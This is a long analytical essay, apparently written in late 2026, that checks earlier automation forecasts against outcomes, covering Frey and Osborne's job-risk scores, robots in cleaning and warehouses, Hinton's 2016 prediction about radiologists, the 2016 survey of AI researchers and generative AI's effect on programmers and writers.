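Cleaning offers a longer test, because shops have sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2002. In 2018, the United States had about 1.5 million maids and housekeepers, almost exactly as many as in 2008, and 2.4 million janitors, slightly more than in 2008. Frey and Osborne had scored both jobs just below the high-risk line and cited the rapid growth in household robots as support for their findings on service jobs. That growth was real, but cleaners also change beds and clean baths, which a robot vacuum can't do.

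Gardening is a more ambiguous case. Employment of groundskeepers was flat from 2008 to 2018, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected it to grow by 18 percent. Robot lawnmowers were on sale throughout that period and could in principle have had some effect. But one of the inventors of the robot vacuum doubted that robot mowers would adapt easily to commercial properties, where many groundskeepers work.

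The White House used Frey and Osborne's scores to warn that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, but it also wrote that jobs requiring manual dexterity would probably stay in demand in the near term because robots were still clumsy. The second forecast was better for the many low-paid jobs that require dexterity, such as cooking and cleaning. The White House was also right that machines would affect drivers before housecleaners. A self-driving car has a destination and traffic rules to follow, while a robot told to "clean the house" has to work out what needs doing.

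### Why engineers change the workplace

Moravec's paradox describes how hard it is to give machines a small child's perception and movement, but it doesn't explain why work in a kitchen or on a roof is so hard for them. Frey and Osborne explained this well in 2013, though their scores didn't reflect it. A robot has to pick out objects in a cluttered scene, judge what they are like, plan how to move one without knocking over another, and notice when it has dropped something. It also needs hands that can feel what they are holding and are soft enough to grip it without crushing it.

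The robot then has to do all this reliably, with small variations, thousands of times a day. If it handles 2,000 items a day and succeeds with 99 percent of them, it fails 20 times a day, and a person may have to fix each failure. An employer who has to keep someone nearby to do this may save very little.

Engineers have therefore usually automated manual work by changing the work itself. Frey and Osborne's example is the lamplighter, who carried a ladder from post to post. Electric lamps first made the job simple enough for children to do on their way past, and later one substation could switch on whole streets. Kiva Systems, a robotics firm that Amazon bought in 2012, put barcode stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could navigate by reading them.

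Electric streetlights replaced lamplighters without copying what they did, so a job isn't safe just because no robot could do it the way a person does. But redesigning the work takes money and control over the place where it happens. Amazon can lay out a warehouse to suit its machines and then repeat the layout elsewhere. This is harder in roofing, because roofers work on a different building every week and don't own the buildings.

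Robots are much more common in factories and warehouses than in restaurants, hotels and other places that weren't designed around them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, and Amazon announced that year that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Firms around the world bought fewer than 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including those for warehouses, or about one for every ten janitors in the United States alone.

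Robots have improved a great deal. Broady and colleagues describe Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics that uses a single AI model to walk, grasp and keep its balance. It can recover when it drops something, and its makers did not have to train it separately for each task. Newer vision systems build three-dimensional models of objects, which helps robots pick up goods in changing surroundings, and a four-legged robot called ANYmal can return a badminton shuttlecock. Frey and Osborne had said robots lacked these abilities. But the evidence comes mostly from research and demonstrations, and it doesn't establish that a humanoid can work a full restaurant shift at a lower cost than a cook.

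### Wrong or only early

Forecasters who gave no firm date can claim they were just early, so it is fairer to check whether a machine that does the job is now in use and spreading.

By that test, the forecasts about taxi drivers look early. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year from 3,600 cars, it would reach about 460,000 by late 2033, around the end of Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast period. That would be enough to replace most American taxi and ride-sharing drivers. Seven doublings in a row would be hard for a company that has to buy every car, but the idea is no longer absurd. Truck drivers are further from being replaced, and a freight company would have to expand its driverless fleet much faster to affect most of 2 million jobs by the same date.

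The forecasts for roofers, cement masons and restaurant cooks look wrong for the period they covered. No machine does these jobs at scale. A breakthrough in robotics could still automate them by 2033, but that would not make the forecasts right, because Frey and Osborne said they were counting only on technology that was already close.

Forklift driving is the most awkward case because Frey and Osborne had good reasons for their score. Warehouses have flat floors and few surprises, and in 2013 they called forklifts "imminently automatable". Yet employment grew by 28 percent in five years, probably because online shopping created more work than robots could take over. In 2023 Frey and Osborne still listed forklift drivers among the workers machines were likely to replace. They may be right about the technology, but anyone who had used their score to predict the number of forklift jobs would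 have expected a fall instead of a rise.

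## Radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, are the best-known professionals whom AI did not replace as soon as predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, AI can read some kinds of scan as well as most specialists. But the United States has more radiologists than in 2016, and hospitals can't find enough of them.

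### What Hinton claimed

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, would outperform radiologists within five years. "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," he added, according to The New Republic. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

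His forecast was about what AI would be able to do, but his advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would need far fewer of them. American radiologists train for about ten years after college, so someone who started in 2016 would be entering the job market around now, which makes today's market a fair test of the advice.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and did not object to Hinton's forecast. Ezekiel Emanuel, a well-known oncologist, made the same mistake in 2017, when he said that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025). Martin Ford had made a similar argument in 2009.

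### How well AI reads scans

On narrow tasks, Hinton seemed right almost immediately. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a program released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But developers often test such programs on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, and accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

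Radiologists also had reason to distrust good test results. In the 1990s, software for spotting breast cancer did well in trials, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about 74 percent of mammograms. Yet researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancer.

The strongest evidence for newer software is a Swedish trial on real patients, whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software rated each mammogram's risk, sent it to one or two radiologists based on that rating, and marked anything suspicious.

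In a breast cancer trial, screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for ordinary screening, and caused no more false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer that screening missed (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to make it unlikely that AI increases the rate of missed cancers by 20 percent or more.

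The trial shows that software can do most of a second reader's work, since a 44 percent cut leaves an average of about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2. It doesn't show that software can work alone, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so software could save them much less work this way.

A radiologist also has to notice any problem on a scan, not just one disease. The most impressive result on this broader task came in September 2026, when *Science* published a study of RADAR, a program that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions at once. Alibaba's research institute developed it with a hospital in Hangzhou. Its designers watched radiologists work through a scan organ by organ, then trained the program to match each organ with the part of the written report that described it.

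RADAR was more accurate on average than 23 of the 26 radiologists who took the same test, according to *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The three who beat it were senior doctors. RADAR did almost as well at eight other hospitals as at the one where it was developed, which earlier programs often failed to do. But those hospitals tested it on past scans, which is weaker evidence than a trial like the Swedish one.

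General-purpose AI models have done less well on hard cases, though they have improved quickly. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models for a single diagnosis of each of 50 difficult images. The radiologists scored 83 percent, the trainees 45 percent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51 percent, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025).

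By mid-2026, the most accurate model could name the disease nearly as often as radiologists on a new set of 200 cases, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The main score also took confidence into account: a confident right answer earned points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists got 989 points out of 2,000 and the highest-scoring model got 758, because the models' confidence was a less reliable sign that they were right. The researchers chose hard cases, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on routine scans.

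The number of approved products makes AI look more capable than it is. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). But most are designed to detect one condition in one type of image, and a product that only assists a radiologist just has to match tools already on sale. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the programs. Few programs cover the spine or the thyroid, and ultrasound is particularly difficult because the images have no standard angle.

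Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong, because in 2021 no program could read anything like the range of scans that a radiologist reads. His ten-year forecast was much closer. In tests, AI now matches or beats most specialists at finding common cancers on mammograms and at reading abdominal CT scans. It has not been shown to do so across all of radiology, and the best specialists still did better on the hardest cases.

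### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The part of the forecast about employment was clearly wrong. The table combines US figures from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, with Mousa's count of training places and the official projection that GRASP Lab quotes.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Job advertisements, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |
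| Average pay, 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year |
| Training places offered, 2025 | 1,208, a record |
| Projected job growth, 2024–34 | 5%, compared with 3% for all occupations |

Growth of 10 percent in a decade is close to the growth in total US employment, so the vacancies and pay are better evidence that hospitals still want radiologists. According to Mousa, average pay rose 48 percent between 2015 and 2025, while consumer prices rose by about a third.

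The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55 percent after 2016, to 400, while bringing in more than 250 AI models for radiology and other departments, according to Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. This shows that a hospital can use a lot of AI and still hire radiologists. But the Mayo Clinic is large and famous, and its radiology staff grew more than five times as fast as the profession.

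If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting radiology trainees in 2017, about five or six annual classes of roughly a thousand radiologists would now be missing, on top of the existing shortage.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. The figure is old and probably too low for radiologists who work remotely. Jeff Chang, who later founded a company that makes AI for radiologists, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Software that reads scans is a much greater threat to someone with a job like that.

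Demand also grew. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and partly because faster, cheaper scanning encourages doctors to order more scans. Something similar happened in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity on CT scans nearly doubled within a year, but no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

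More scans also require more radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites an estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a region of its size would normally have.

American rules and insurance contracts are still written on the assumption that a doctor will read the scan. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor, and a company that retrains its model needs new approval. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. They fear that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients, and diagnostic errors already account for roughly a third of malpractice payouts.

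Even a program that beats radiologists on average may not make them unnecessary. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines software that finds 95 percent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 percent. A radiologist would still catch some of those it misses, but only if radiologists keep examining the images themselves. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists using the software of the time found barely half of the cancers, while those without it found 68 percent. Many seem to have assumed that an image was clean if the software hadn't marked it.

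Some hospital managers think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion article that disagrees with him. Programs like RADAR make the rules matter more, but for most of the decade the rules probably mattered less than the limits of the software. Even if the law had allowed it, no hospital could have replaced a radiologist with dozens of programs that each looked for one disease.

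### Hinton's correction and Gans's defence

Hinton has revised his forecast several times. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would take another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. That July, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most images within about five years, with radiologists "just checking up on them". He thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was.

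Hinton gives his fullest explanation in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he calls his prediction a bad one. He had not realised that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist because he didn't much like people, and whose work was only interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

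This is a better explanation than the one he gave in 2025. Even if he had meant only that AI would read the images, telling people to stop training radiologists made sense only if he also thought that reading images was almost the whole job, and he now admits that he did. He has since made a similar forecast about call centres, where he expects AI to replace everyone because he thinks cheaper answers won't lead people to make many more calls.

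Gans partly defends Hinton's claim. He separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training radiologists, which depended on economics and medicine. Gans found the prediction compelling at the time and thinks AI has affected radiology much as Hinton expected, though less completely. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans co-wrote, listed work that would still need people, such as choosing which image to take and deciding when to overrule the software, but left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do it.

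The distinction is useful, but it understates the error in timing, since the prediction also missed its five-year date. Gans was too pessimistic about the technology. He wrote that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for, but RADAR now does much of this for the abdomen.

Gans also compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, arguing that because their work seemed unusually easy to automate, their continued employment should make people less worried about other jobs. This is less reassuring for workers who lack radiologists' legal protection. Machines make 94 percent of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram, according to Mousa, and no law requires a licensed moderator to approve them.

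### Whether the forecast put people off

Some students may have taken Hinton's advice. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that he knew "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries the hype will discourage medical students and worsen the shortage.

This is weak evidence. The trainee was describing a few acquaintances, who had also read many other articles predicting the end of radiology. Reincke was worried about what might happen, and she says radiology is still one of the most competitive specialties, which suggests that students have not stayed away in large numbers. The record number of training places doesn't settle the question, because it reflects how many trainees hospitals want, not how many students apply. Hinton may have changed some people's careers,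 but there is little reason to blame him for the shortage.

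## The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do 32 tasks and four jobs, ranging from folding laundry to surgery. Because the same panel gave dates for all of them, the answers are the clearest test of whether experts knew the order in which machines would learn to do things. The panel was about right on translation, but expected AI to write simple code and school essays about three years later than it did. It expected robots to fold laundry by 2022, which was too early. It expected AI to do research mathematics in 2059, but AI was doing it in 2026.

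### How the panel gave its dates

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 21 percent replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. The respondents broadly resembled a random sample of those who didn't reply, though they had fewer citations. They were experts in machine learning, mostly at universities, and probably few of them knew much about retail work or surgery.

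Each researcher answered questions about four randomly chosen tasks, so each task's forecast date rests on only 24 to 52 answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the questions. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could get a machine to do it within a year, even if no lab wanted to. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

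Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, with the probability rising from 0 towards 1 over time, and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Here F₁(t) is the first researcher's probability that the task will be feasible within t years, and N is the number of researchers. The forecast year is the one in which F reaches 0.5. This can differ a lot from a typical researcher's answer. If half of the panel were sure that a task would take ten years and the other half were sure it would take a hundred, F would stay at 0.5 between those dates, and a forecast from the middle of that range would match no researcher's answer.

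### The milestones in December 2026

The table keeps close to the survey's wording because several of the results depend on small differences in wording. For the three jobs, the machine has to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people do.

| What the machine has to do | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the typical clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Late: not met by 2023, and still not clearly met |
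| Translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met roughly on time |
| Write short, readable Python code for simple algorithms from a description and examples | 2024 | Met in 2021, 3 years early |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more | 2024 | Cannot be settled |
| Write a school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met by 2023, 3 years early |
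| Truck driver | 2027 | Not due yet, and not met |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Not due yet, and not met |
| Write fiction good enough to reach the New York Times best-seller list | 2049 | Cannot be settled |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | Met by 2026, at least 24 years early |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Not due yet, and not met |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals, including thinking of the theorems | 2059 | Met in 2026 on a fair reading, 33 years early |

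The dates for code and essays come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander graded the survey in 2023. In 2016 a plagiarism detector was a program that looked for copied text, so a newly written essay passes, though a teacher might object that there is now software that looks for AI writing.

It may never be clear whether two of the milestones have been met. One was for AI to write fiction "good enough" to reach the best-seller list, but sales also depend on publicity and the author's fame, so poor sales wouldn't prove that an AI's novel wasn't good enough. The other, phone banking, depends on how annoyed customers get, and banks have little reason to publish that. Unfortunately, phone banking was also the closest thing in the survey to an ordinary clerical job.

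Laundry is hard to score for a different reason. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations, but the survey's standard was much higher: the speed of a shop worker. Folding laundry is also the only physical task in the table whose date has passed. The evidence that robots progressed more slowly than the panel expected is therefore weaker than the evidence that software progressed faster, although driverless trucks have little time left to meet the 2027 date.

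Early reviews of the survey were favourable. Alexander found that the panel had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and called its accuracy "mind-boggling". He counted the essay forecast as exactly on time because he used the median answer among people who had named a year, which was 2023. Grace and colleagues' averaged curve gives 2026, which would make the forecast three years too late.

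Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023, when the panel had expected about nine. He also calculated the panel's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). The panel scored 0.19, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who answers 50 percent to everything.

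To test whether the researchers had put the tasks in the right order, Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks. The score worsened to 0.31, which suggests the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. But giving every task the same 28 percent chance, roughly the share the panel expected to be feasible by then, would have scored about 0.22. The panel's separate forecasts for each task scored only slightly better than that. Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and games.

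The panel's predicted order has since come to look worse. Five of the milestones in the table have been met, and four (laundry, trucks, shops and surgery) have not, or not clearly. Pairing each of the five with each of the four gives 20 pairs, and the panel ordered ten of them correctly, which is no better than chance. All ten mistakes involve either laundry or mathematics. The table isn't a random sample, and mathematics takes up two of its eleven rows, so this count exaggerates how poorly the panel did. It correctly expected translation, code and essays before truck driving, retail and surgery. Its main error was to expect machines to learn mathematics last.

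### Mathematics

Research mathematics had the latest forecast date of all 32 tasks, six years after the date for surgeons. For most of the following decade this seemed sensible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, as late as April 2024, AI trailed people at competition mathematics in a survey of published results. Three months later a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for the world's best school students.

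In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

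The survey's wording sets three conditions: the theorems must be publishable, and AI must prove them routinely and autonomously. AI now proves publishable theorems routinely if that means often, but not if it means that AI usually succeeds. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on roughly one in eleven. The model also worked largely autonomously, since it received a single prompt for most problems.

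The third condition, that the machine should think of the theorems itself, is the doubtful one, because people had chosen the problems. But people can choose a problem without stating the theorem. Mathematicians had long asked how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size, and many expected an exponent of 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4, a figure the AI apparently arrived at itself. Even if the condition requires AI to choose good problems for itself, and that takes another five years, the forecast will have been 28 years too late.

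The Putnam result follows from the other results. A system that settles questions professionals have failed to answer for decades can presumably solve Putnam problems, which are hard for talented students but have known solutions.

When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, researchers' forecasts had changed most for mathematics. By Alexander's figures, the typical date for AI proving publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, to 2037, and the date for the Putnam math competition moved 24 years earlier, to 2027. Both changes were in the right direction. The 2023 panel, surveyed after ChatGPT appeared, moved many other dates but hardly changed the one for theorems. Its members expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem.

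### Every task or every job

The survey is quoted most often for its forecast of when machines could do all human work, but it produced two such forecasts, 77 years apart. One group of respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their averaged forecast was 2061, then 45 years away. A smaller group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast was 2138, then 122 years away.

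Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The date forecast for automating every job should therefore have been no later than the date for every task. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI.

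The question about replacing every worker was whether machines "could be built" to do each job. In the later surveys, both questions also came with the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, misreads the question when it says replacing every worker takes longer because employers are slow to adopt new machines. It describes full automation as something that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

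The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, people had to do the same for four specific jobs (truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher) and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. By then they had several difficult cases in mind. Among those who named years, the typical answer for AI researchers, their own job, was 50 years, while the other group's typical answer for every task was 40. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

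The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Researchers who named a year typically gave surgeons an even chance of being automatable by 2046. Those who gave probabilities typically put the chance at 20 percent by 2036 and did not reach 50 percent until 2066. For truck drivers, both versions gave an even chance in ten years. Where the researchers had studied made a similar difference. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 44 years sooner than those who took it in North America, but the two groups' dates for truck drivers were less than six months apart. The researchers seem to have had real opinions about self-driving trucks, which companies were already testing, and to have been guessing about the distant future.

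This also affects the table of milestones, because the dates for jobs came from the sequence of questions that seems to push answers later. If the researchers had dated surgery the same way as the other tasks, they might well have put it before 2053. The wait they expected between robot surgeons and AI mathematicians would then be even longer than the table shows.

### How the dates have moved

| Survey | Replies | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every job |
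|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the six years after 2016, the forecast date for every task barely moved, while the date for every job moved 26 years further into the future. Only 97 people answered the question about jobs in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of that change may be chance. Then, in the fourteen months around the release of ChatGPT, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every job moved 48 years earlier. It was reasonable to react to ChatGPT, but if one product can move a forecast by 48 years, the original forecast can't have been based on much evidence.

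Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date for an individual task slipped by three years, about halfway between no change and the six-year slip that would result if researchers always said a task was the same number of years away. Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as six for something hard but not impossible, regardless of the current year. A panel that does this will look very accurate once, when the task is finally achieved six years after a forecast. This may partly explain why the 2016 panel did so well on essays.

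The 2022 panel's answers support him. An AI program beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Grace's team kept the question so that the surveys would match, and the 2022 respondents predicted that AI would reach the milestone in 2027. They may have been confused by a question about something that had already happened. But that wouldn't explain their forecasts for five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 panel expected tasks to become feasible and the order in which they did.

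In 2023 the researchers moved their dates earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 still had later dates than the first panel had given them. The dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons had also moved later. The researchers seem to have learned from experience about truck drivers, since several companies had by then missed their own deadlines for driverless vehicles. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that answers which change so much with the wording can't be an accurate guide.

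No later round seems to have replaced the 2023 survey. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results in a July forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that those of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The April 2026 review of AI forecasts still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

A smaller, more recent panel of experts also expected AI to learn to program more slowly than it did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the typical expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of one set of these problems, though the problems change over time and a model could do worse on a later set.

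## Programmers, writers and translators

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, soon reached several professions that forecasters in the 2010s had considered safe. Frey and Osborne gave writers, designers and software developers some of their lowest risk scores, but within about ten years language models could do a large part of the work. So far, little evidence suggests that many of these workers have lost their jobs. Software developers have become a larger share of the American workforce, but firms have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties, which is the clearest evidence of harm.

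The table gives computerisation probabilities from the appendix to Frey and Osborne's 2013 study.

| Occupation | Computerisation probability |
|---|---|
| Art directors | 0.023 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 |
| Editors | 0.055 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Reporters and correspondents | 0.11 |
| Software developers (systems) | 0.13 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
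| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 |

Technical writers, who produce manuals and instructions, are the obvious exception. The Oxford workshop labelled them fully automatable, and they are the only occupation in the table that it judged directly. The classifier inferred the other nine scores. It put translators and programmers in the middle, where the ratings did not clearly indicate whether a job could be automated.

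Frey and Osborne predicted much more automation in their discussion of the technology than their scores implied, and not only in software. They wrote that machines would soon take over legal writing but not persuasion, yet they rated lawyers even less likely to be automated than application developers. The discussion was a better forecast than the scores in the appendix.

### Why the bottlenecks gave way

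In 2013 Frey and Osborne thought it was fairly easy for a computer to produce something new. A program could already compose music or make thousands of drawings. They thought the hard part was making something people would value, because a programmer would first have to state "our creative values" clearly enough to encode them, and people disagree about those values and change their minds.

Frey and Osborne made a similar argument about social skills. They assumed that somebody would have to give the machine all the common sense that people rely on but find hard to put into words. The evidence at the time supported them. Since 1990, judges in an annual competition called the Loebner Prize had tried to tell chatbots from people in typed conversation, and the chatbots kept failing to pass as human.

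Both arguments raise Polanyi's problem again. Frey and Osborne had just explained how a machine could get round it in driving by learning from examples, and they had described the same method working on language. Human experts translate United Nations documents into six languages, which gave Google a huge stock of examples and a way to check its translation program's output. But Frey and Osborne did not expect learning from examples to work for jokes, sales talk or conversation.

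Language models learned all of these from examples. A model reads a piece of text and estimates, at each point, how likely every possible next word is. The probability it gives to a whole passage is the product of these estimates:

P(passage) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the first word, and P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to give real text a higher probability. Suppose the text is a customer's angry email followed by the company's reply. A model that has learned the signs of anger, and how companies usually respond to it, will predict the reply better than one that hasn't. Predicting a courtroom argument or a computer program likewise improves with skill in producing them, so the model acquires some of that skill even though nobody has defined it.

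Predicting text doesn't by itself make a model helpful or funny, since much of what people write is neither. Developers therefore ask people to rate or compare the model's answers, and train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. This deals with the problem of stating creative values, because the raters only have to recognise a good answer.

AI worked first for text and code because so much of both already existed in digital form. Frey and Osborne later wrote that a person would need a thousand lifetimes to read a language model's training text. A computer can also run code to check whether it works. Nobody has comparable data for physical work. Cooks have written millions of recipes, but they leave almost no record of how hard they gripped the knife. Frey and Osborne similarly note that the internet is full of photographs, but few of them show anyone taking one.

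### What Frey and Osborne conceded in 2023

Frey and Osborne returned to the subject after the release of GPT-4, which had scored in roughly the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam. They asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do, and largely concluded that they had for work done on a screen.

On social skills, they now thought that AI could replace people in many online interactions. They wrote that if someone can do a task remotely, a machine can potentially do it. Their examples included Walmart's use of AI to negotiate prices with suppliers, although negotiation was one of the nine ratings they had used to identify safe jobs. They expected telemarketers, call centre operators and travel agents to "vanish". They had scored travel agents at 0.099 in 2013, so this was a bigger change of mind than they acknowledged.

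They also conceded that AI could do creative work that recombines existing ideas, and they thought copy editors would probably lose their jobs. They claimed some credit for foreseeing generative AI, because they had rated fashion models as high risk and digital models had since appeared. However, the number of human fashion models in the United States more than doubled between 2019 and 2024.

### What they maintained

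Frey and Osborne still thought that work built on in-person relationships was safe from automation, because language models produce made-up facts and a company won't want to risk losing an important customer by relying on one. They noted that Amazon gives its biggest brands a human account manager and uses AI for smaller contracts. They also still considered most manual work in unpredictable places safe for the time being.

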